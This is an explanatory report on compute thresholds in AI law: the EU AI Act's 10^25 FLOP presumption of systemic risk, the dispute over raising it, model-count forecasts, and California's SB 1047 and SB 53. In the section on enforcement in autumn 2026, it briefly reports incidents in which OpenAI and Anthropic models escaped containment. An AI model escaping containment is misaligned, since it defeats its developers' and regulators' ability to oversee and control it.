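Other articles of the Act use weaker or stronger wording than Article 51(3). Under Article 52(4) the Commission "is empowered" to update the criteria in Annex XIII, so it may choose not to. Under Article 2(13), a provision on high-risk products added in 2026, it "shall adopt" delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Article 51(3) also uses "shall" but sets no date, and the duty arises only "when necessary".

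The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe the Commission only as "empowered" to adjust the thresholds. The *General FAQ* that accompanies them states that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary", which is closer to the text of the Act.

The Commission's duty to amend the 10^25 threshold has no deadline, which makes it difficult to enforce. EU law lets a member state, Parliament or the Council sue the Commission for failing to act. In 2015, in a case Sweden brought over a different law, the EU's General Court found that the Commission had broken its obligations by not adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But that law had set a deadline of December 2013, which the Commission had missed. Someone suing over the 10^25 threshold would have to persuade the judges that it had so clearly stopped reflecting the state of the art that the Commission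 could not reasonably conclude otherwise.

The Commission could defend itself fairly well, because it is unclear whether the number should go up or down. Article 51(3) allows it to "amend" the thresholds, which covers both raising and lowering them. Of its two examples of technological developments, algorithmic improvements favour a lower number, and more efficient hardware favours a higher one if the class of covered models is to stay small.

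The definition of high-impact capabilities mostly supports raising the threshold, because a fixed number covers more and more models that don't meet the definition. Lowering it would make sense if developers began to match the leading models with less than 10^25 operations, though designation already covers such models one at a time. An argument for lowering it that rests only on danger fits poorly with the definition, even if it may be good policy.

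### What the Treaty leaves to the legislators

Article 290 allows the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Essential elements are reserved for Parliament and the Council, and the Court of Justice has held that they include rules that require political choices. The 10^25 threshold may be essential, since raising it to 10^26 could free many companies from testing and reporting duties.

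The 10^25 figure is probably not essential. The legislators made the political choice when they decided that the most advanced models should carry extra duties and defined those duties. The figure helps identify these models, and the legislators called it initial and asked for adjustments.

The same reasoning limits the Commission. A threshold of 10^30 would cover no model for years, and one of 10^23 would cover hundreds of ordinary models. With either, the Commission would in effect replace the class of models the legislators defined with one of its own. It also cannot rewrite the class directly, because Article 97 lists every provision it may change or supplement by delegated act, and the list includes neither the definitions in Article 3 nor the duties in Article 55.

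The Commission also appears unable to replace compute with another measure. Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks, so it could put a capability test beside the operation count, but the wording hardly allows it to remove the count. No court has had reason to test any of these limits, because the Act's July 2026 text still has the original figure.

Article 51(3) refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the general test of high-impact capabilities. The mention of paragraph 1 may be left over from an earlier draft. It could also become important by supporting a broad reading, in which the Commission can define by delegated act how good a model's test results must be before it counts as one of the most advanced.

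### The amendments of July 2026

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 without changing the 10^25 threshold. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. None of its 43 amending points changes Article 51, 52 or 55 or Annex XIII, according to the official text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

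The amending regulation changes three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two unrelated powers, which run for five years from 27 July 2026. The power under Article 51(3) still runs for five years from 1 August 2024, as in the older wording on activeMind.legal's *Article 97* page. According to the law-firm summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq, 2026), the regulation does not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

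Leaving 10^25 unchanged does not show that the legislators endorse it. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe the changes as "targeted amendments" for certain implementation problems, such as late technical standards. The legislators may have seen no reason to change a number that the Commission can change without them.

### Numbers that need no delegated act

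Two other compute figures that affect general-purpose models in the EU come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, not from the Act.

The first, 10^23, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality", which a small developer can't easily measure. The Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. GPT-3, at about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify. The criterion is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition because it performs only one narrow task, and a model below 10^23 can fall inside if it is unusually versatile.

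The Commission derived 10^23 from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. By the parameter method, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That is slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model 400 times larger. The Commission therefore set a high bar for "a large amount of data", which benefits small developers.

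The Commission has already changed its compute threshold for identifying general-purpose AI models once. In a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, it proposed a value below 10^23 operations, based partly on examples of models trained with less than that amount. It later excluded those examples because they were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act was meant to cover. By 18 July it had raised the threshold to 10^23. Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the change, although the Commission showed a draft to member states' representatives on the AI Board.

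The second figure applies to companies that modify somebody else's model, for example by training it further on their own data. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently exceed a third. It chose a fraction because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model, so a single absolute number would have treated modifiers of large models more strictly.

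A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if not. For a closed model that took as much compute as Llama, this fallback is almost four times as strict as the usual rule. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, the 3.3 × 10^24 figure would rise with it.

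| | 10^25 | 10^23 | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether to presume systemic risk | Whether a model is general-purpose | Whether a modifier becomes a provider |
| Where it stands | Article 51(2) of the AI Act | Commission guidelines | Commission guidelines |
| How it changes | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can stop | New guidelines | New guidelines |
| Binding on providers | Yes, subject to rebuttal | No | No |

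The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores the 10^23 criterion is counting on winning in court if challenged. The two numbers therefore have considerable practical effect, even though the Commission can change them by itself.

The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it has promised to review them when experience, technology or the market makes it necessary. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added a procedural requirement that the Commission involve the AI Board when issuing guidelines under the Act. In April 2026 the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page mentioned no revision, and the Commission's current page on Article 51 still refers readers to the guidelines.

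## The dispute over raising the EU threshold

The Commission has had the power to change the 10^25 threshold since August 2024, and within a year some member states were asking it to do so. It had not changed the threshold by December 2026. The dispute is about whether the threshold now covers too many models, and which models the EU would no longer track if the Commission raised it.

### France and Germany ask for a higher number

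In July 2025, days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the news service MLex, that the briefing would take place at the AI Board's next meeting, on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

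France had an obvious interest in a higher threshold. In mid-2025, the Paris-based company Mistral was the only EU developer on the research group Epoch AI's list of models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Epoch estimated that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, so even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have freed both from the presumption of systemic risk.

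No German developer was on the list. German companies that adapt other developers' models could still benefit from a higher threshold, because the fallback limit for modifications is a third of the legal threshold and would rise too. Few companies use that much compute to modify a model, so Germany was probably thinking more of models its companies might train later.

Some researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI also wanted a change, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already rebut the presumption when they notify the Commission, so a new mechanism would be most useful for older models that rivals have since overtaken. The Commission could then keep the threshold fairly low and exempt older models one at a time.

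According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider plans for simplifying EU digital rules. Those plans led to the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Keeping the two separate gave the Commission more control, because Parliament and the Council could have amended a new threshold proposed in the Omnibus but can only accept or reject a delegated act. It also meant the Commission didn't have to decide on a legislative timetable.

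By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross 10^25 in the following months, and pointed to a tension between adapting the rules to new technology and keeping them predictable for companies.

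### How the largest runs left the threshold behind

When negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, it was close to the compute used in the largest training runs of the day. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25.

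In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. That is 46 times the EU threshold and almost five times the 10^26 threshold that US lawmakers have used. The record for training compute rose 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok-3, or about fivefold a year. But Grok-3 was unusually large for its time. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, and Epoch's rough estimate for it is 6.4 × 10^25, about a seventh as much.

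Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) breaks the growth of the largest runs into three trends:

- spending on hardware for the largest run grows about threefold a year;
- each dollar of hardware buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed as a year earlier;
- the run itself lasts about 13% longer.

The product of these factors is about 4.4, close to the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch uses in its forecast. Spending contributes the most and is also the easiest to interrupt. In Epoch's cautious scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, while in its middle scenario it reaches $200 billion by 2030.

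Poleg's *Frontier training compute* finds that the record for training compute in Epoch's database was still growing exponentially up to August 2026, but warns that recent estimates are uncertain. If the record has grown four- to fivefold a year since Grok-3, the largest run in December 2026 would be between about 6 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 operations, or 600 to 900 times the EU threshold.

At that pace, growth in training compute offsets a tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months. In December 2023 the threshold was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Raising it to 10^26, the figure Erben and colleagues recommend in their study for the Joint Research Centre, would have restored that ratio in early 2025, because 10^26 is about a fifth of Grok-3's compute. By December 2026 the same ratio would require a threshold of roughly 10^27.

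### How many models are above each line

Developers disclose so little that outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed 10^25 operations of training compute. Epoch estimated the training compute of recent releases from companies with enough hardware, models at the top of the benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models with at least 10^25 operations. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out.

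When a developer had published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its test scores. It fitted a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to find the compute that matched the other model's score. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the result was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten of them speculative. Its estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is one of the rough ones, so that model may not have crossed the threshold.

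The number of models above the threshold still rose quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports, from Epoch's data, four models above 10^25 at the end of 2023 and 24 at the end of 2024. By April 2025 there were about 30, two of them above 10^26.

In Epoch's mid-2025 list, too, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, and some of those may also be above 10^26. The remaining 23 are between 10^25 and 10^26. On these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, which the Commission had used to explain why it wanted 10^25.

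Epoch counts models worldwide, so its number differs from the number under EU supervision. The Act does not cover models offered only outside the EU, which may include some of the Chinese models on the list. Epoch also included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. But a company that heavily modifies a model can become the provider of a new one under EU rules, and Epoch does not count modified versions separately. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would be a better guide to the Commission's workload than any outside estimate.

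### What the forecasts said

Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be of much use in planning an office's staff. The low end was too low from the start, since Epoch had already counted 33 by mid-2025. The high end was never likely, because Epoch expected developers to release between 61 and 88 notable models of any size in 2025, depending on the counting method, and only some of those would exceed 10^25.

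Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, produced a narrower forecast in April 2025. They started with the world's total AI compute and assumed that it grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight because it came from a more detailed analysis. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

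Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, each size band of models received about ten times as much compute in total as the band ten times smaller, so around 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model each year took between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. They kept these proportions fixed and had a program draw models at random in each size band until their combined compute used up the band's share. They ran the program 1,000 times to get a range of results.

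The table compares their forecast with Epoch's, which covers only 10^26. The figures are running totals at the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
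| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | no figure |

Epoch forecasts 235 models above 10^26 operations at the start of 2030, with 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its most aggressive one. The two forecasts agree fairly well up to the end of 2026 and then diverge. Both use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The database also omits many lesser-known models. This matters more as the largest training runs move further above a threshold, because by 2030 a model trained with 10^26 operations may be too ordinary to be recorded.

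Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% interval. That test was fairly easy to pass because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The figures for 2025 are a better check. Epoch's total rose from 24 to 33 in roughly the first half of the year. At the same pace it would have reached about 42 by December, close to the median forecast of 45.

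Evidence for 2026 is less direct. The MLex article of April 2026 reported that tens of new models were expected within months. This suggests at least as much growth as the median forecast, which adds 32 models above 10^25 over the whole year. Hardware has also kept pace with the lower of the two growth estimates that Kumar and Manning combined, which assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Neither figure shows how much of this capacity developers used for training.

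### What a higher threshold would gain

The strongest practical reason to raise the threshold is the regulator's workload. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has to read the documents for every systemic-risk model, follow up on incidents and sometimes test the model. Erben and colleagues expect each assessment to need considerable technical expertise. At the median estimate of 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, a new one would arrive about every 11 days.

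Even with a threshold of 10^26, the AI Office would face 17 new models in 2026, or one every three weeks, according to Kumar and Manning's median projection. The difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds shrinks by 2028, when they project 48 new models above the lower one and 34 above the higher one. They project a total of 47 models above 10^26 at the end of 2027, about the same as the total above 10^25 at the end of 2025. A single tenfold increase would therefore give the AI Office about two years before it faced the same number of models again.

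The AI Office's burden is also lighter for now than one would expect from the totals, because most of the models on Epoch's mid-2025 list are in a transition period that ends in August 2027. Until then, the office mainly has to deal with newer models.

For companies, the argument for a higher threshold is about cost and competition. A training run of 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars, which a medium-sized firm can afford, but the stricter duties require testing, risk assessments and security that a large company can afford more easily. Erben and colleagues warn that a low threshold could keep smaller developers out of the European market. Kumar and Manning add that developers might respond to the rules by withholding covered models, leaving European customers with fewer choices.

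The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising the threshold, since a model that merely equals GPT-4 no longer meets that definition. Erben and colleagues think a threshold of 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### What it would lose

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would shift the work of identifying some dangerous models from developers to the Commission. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations must currently report it. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would have to find that model itself before designating it. It would save effort on supervising moderately capable models but would use some of that effort to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

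How much this matters depends on how capable models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations are. Better methods should make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. A threshold of 10^26 would release the newer model's developer from the duties to test for abilities in hacking and biology and to guard the model's weights, even if those abilities were enough to help someone cause serious harm.

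The rules rely on providers' own reports, which is a further weakness. In November 2026 the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, sent the European Council an open letter. Researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories want full enforcement of the existing rules and argue that the EU should be able to verify what providers claim about their compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration. This concern applies at any threshold, but a higher one would let more developers avoid the stricter duties altogether by giving a low estimate. Under the current threshold, a small underestimate can exempt only a model close to 10^25, and almost no leading model is still that close.

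Some developers will have models near the threshold whether or not it is raised. If it were raised, they would be large companies, and a factor-of-two difference in the compute estimate would decide whether a model exceeds it. If it stayed at 10^25, they would be smaller developers, who may find it harder to estimate compute correctly and have more to lose from the extra duties.

Kumar and Manning say that, besides raising the threshold, governments can hire more staff and make the duties lighter for less risky models, or exclude certain models from the rules. In the EU, lighter duties would suit a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP better than the current rules, which impose either the full set of duties or none. This change would not require a new threshold, but it might require new legislation, since the Commission can't rewrite the duties in Article 55 by delegated act.

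Waiting also creates uncertainty for companies. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations does not know whether it will need a complete risk assessment a year later. Erben and colleagues note that training takes two to six months, long enough for the threshold to change during a run. A company that expects an increase has a reason to put off spending on compliance, but it bears the loss if the increase never comes.

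### Enforcement begins at 10^25

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 with the threshold still at 10^25. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish such a summary, so raising the threshold would not have spared the AI Office the second group of requests.

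By then the Commission had a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the Commission had also named Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The Panel can alert the Commission to individual models, so designation is a more realistic substitute for a low threshold than it was in 2025.

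In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She said that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can use the Panel's recommendations. Her defence of the overall system does not settle whether 10^25 is still the right threshold.

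The bodies that advise the Commission spent the autumn on other matters. The AI Board met on 18 November, and the Commission's summary, as Uuk reports it, includes a review of technological developments but no item on the threshold. The Scientific Panel met five days later. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control as the subjects of the Panel's first work. The Panel had also helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Those companies' newest models are presumably far above both 10^25 and 10^26, so the dispute over the threshold did not affect the Commission's most urgent cases. The incidents may also have made it harder to propose relieving AI developers of safety duties.

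No delegated act has changed the threshold, and there is no sign of a published draft. The European Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 on 23 November 2026. That text would not include an act still open to objections, but so many people outside the Commission take part in the procedure that a pending act would probably have become known.

Any change will now come in 2027 at the earliest. The most important date for providers of older models is 2 August 2027, when their transition period ends. Because the objection period can last six months, the Commission would have to adopt a higher threshold by about the start of February to be sure it was in force by then. If the objection period is not extended, early May would be soon enough. If the Commission acts in time, Mistral Large and many other models from 2023 to 2025 could fall below the new threshold before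 their providers had to meet the stricter duties.

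## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's Legislature has twice passed a bill that regulates AI developers by training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills set the compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and combine it with a dollar threshold. The main difference in how the thresholds can be revised is that SB 1047 would have given a state agency power over the compute figure, while SB 53 leaves both figures to the Legislature.

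### Compute and training cost in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to regulate "covered models." Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million.

Developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that trained on its own chips would therefore have used the same prices as one that rented chips. A later fall in prices would not have exempted a model already in training.

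SB 1047 would have required the developer, before training began, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

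A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold was just under a third of the main one. Unlike the European Commission's later one-third rule, it was fixed and did not scale with the original model's training compute. A company fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations would have reached California's compute threshold by using 3% of that amount.

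SB 1047's compute and cost tests set similar thresholds in 2024. At the speed Meta's chips reached in practice and the rental price Heim and Koessler use, $100 million bought about 8 × 10^25 operations. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum would buy about 1.6 × 10^26 in 2026 and 3.2 × 10^26 in 2028. The cost test would soon have become the stricter of the two, and the compute a model needed to qualify would have risen without any official decision. SB 1047 also adjusted its dollar figures for inflation each year, which would have raised the compute requirement slightly more.

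### An agency that could raise the line but hardly lower it

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. Each regulation would also have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

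The agency could change the compute figure but not the $100 million figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a June draft, reassured small developers that only "future legislative action" could alter the dollar amount. The law firm Covington drew the same distinction on its blog Inside Global Tech, and compared the agency's power over the compute figure with the Commerce Department's under Biden's executive order.

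Because of this restriction, the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that was cheap to train, even though it was supposed to make the definition cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. Suppose it had found that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a weapon, and had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. Such a model cost about $25 million to train at 2024 prices, so the law would still not have covered it.

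### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, described the debate as being about whether to regulate AI systems by the cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous.

He also thought the bill was too strict on large models. It applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

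Newsom's point about small models was sound, and the agency's yearly updates would not have fixed the problem, because the cost floor would still have excluded those models. His preference for judging actual risks is harder to apply to a bill like SB 1047, whose first duties began before training, when there was no system to judge.

Newsom also wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but he did not mention that SB 1047 provided for yearly updates. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same 10^26 figure and sorts companies by revenue, which does not measure what a model can do. Most of his objections to judging models by size also apply to SB 53, but its duties are much lighter. It mainly requires disclosure, so the burden is smaller if the threshold covers a harmless model.

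### How SB 53 changed during 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). At first the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the working group published its final report, Wiener added transparency duties for the largest AI companies and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

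The July draft applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It set no financial threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, proposed also requiring annual revenue of $100 million so that the bill would not overburden small startups.

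The draft also allowed, but did not require, the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" through regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The aim was to keep the definition focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. Without a new regulation, the 10^26 test would have continued to apply.

As in SB 1047, legislators kept one decision for themselves. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with less money, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General was to report to the Legislature with a proposal, but could not bring those developers under the law without a new statute.

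In early September, legislators rewrote much of the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes for a hearing on 11 September. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition and instead required the state's Department of Technology to report to the Legislature each year on whether to change it. The committee did not record which opponents had asked for which change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, other business groups wanted amendments, and the AI company Anthropic supported it.

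The September rewrite widened the bill in one respect. Under the July version with the committee's amendment, a company with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, however large its model. The September version gave every developer of a model above 10^26 operations a short list of duties and reserved the longer list for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
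|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates the definition | Government Operations Agency | Attorney General | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Form of the change | Regulation, with a board's approval | Regulation | New statute |
| Obligation to act | Yes, yearly from 2027 | No | Yearly advice, but no obligation to follow it |
| What stays out of the official's reach | The $100 million training cost | Small developers and those behind the frontier | Every definition |

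### The law as enacted

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner.

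| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a new frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety planning | None | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it yearly |
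| Models used inside the company | None | Send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false or misleading ones | Same, and none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | Same, and an anonymous internal channel |

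The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so the Act provides no fine if a smaller developer fails to report an incident. The Attorney General might still be able to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices, and employees who suffer retaliation can go to court themselves.

The duties also apply model by model, so a large frontier developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it has trained others with 10^27.

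### Two invented companies

A hypothetical company, Alder, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $200 million last year. Another, Birch, has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and earned $50 billion last year.

Alder is a frontier developer because training its model took twice the threshold amount of compute. Its revenue is below $500 million, so it isn't a large frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework and faces no civil penalty under the Act.

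Birch has no duties under the Act. Its revenue is 100 times the limit, but revenue matters only for a company that is already a frontier developer, and Birch has not trained a frontier model. Birch would still have no duties if its model were better than Alder's at planning cyberattacks.

| | Alder: 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million revenue | Birch: 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
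| SB 1047 | Full duties, because training cost roughly $250 million at 2024 prices | None |
| SB 53, July 2025, with the committee's revenue test | Full duties | None |
| SB 53 as enacted | Short list of duties | None |
| EU AI Act, if the company offers the model there | Presumption of systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk |

Alder would become a large frontier developer on 1 January after a year in which its revenue exceeded $500 million. It would also become one if a company like Birch bought it, because the Act adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate.

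Birch would have the full set of duties as soon as it started a training run that it intended to exceed 10^26 operations. It would also have them if it used more than 5 × 10^25 further operations on reinforcement learning for its existing model, because the total would then exceed the threshold.

Alder's case also shows a weakness of revenue as a measure of resources. Its model cost roughly $250 million to train, more than the company earned in a year, so investors must have paid for much of it. A startup that had raised $10 billion and sold nothing would also escape the longer list. SB 1047, which measured what a company spent on a model, would have covered both. But revenue is easier to establish than the market value of a training run, and a successful developer of large models will probably pass $500 million in revenue before long.

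### Which test wears out first

The compute test becomes outdated much faster than the revenue test. When Newsom signed SB 53, the threshold of 10^26 operations was about a fifth of Grok-3's estimated training compute. If the largest runs have kept growing at the recent pace, it is now between a sixtieth and a ninetieth of the compute used in the largest run. Crowell & Moring warned clients in *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* that few models met the threshold but that many more soon would.

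The compute test will therefore exclude fewer and fewer serious developers, and falling prices add to this. If computing prices keep halving every two years, a run of 10^26 operations that cost about $125 million in 2024 would cost about $31 million in 2028. More companies like Alder will then have the short list of duties, and whether a developer needs a safety framework will depend mostly on the revenue test.

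Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models below the threshold. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, supports the Act but criticizes its "static threshold" for this reason. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. On that estimate, Birch's model could match a 10^26 model trained with methods from 16 months earlier, and Birch would still have no duties.

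SB 53 does not index the $500 million to inflation, although SB 1047 indexed its dollar figures. The effect is small. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in 2035 would be worth about $370 million in 2025 prices. The growth of AI companies will enlarge the class sooner. If Alder doubled its revenue every year, it would pass $500 million in its second year. Inflation and growth both bring more companies into the large class, so an unchanged SB 53 will cover more developers each year at both levels.

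### The yearly review under section 22757.14

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the Act's definitions. The Department mainly approves and oversees the state's IT projects. It does not supervise AI developers, and the Act gives it no right to see their compute figures.

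Under the section, "frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced developers among them.

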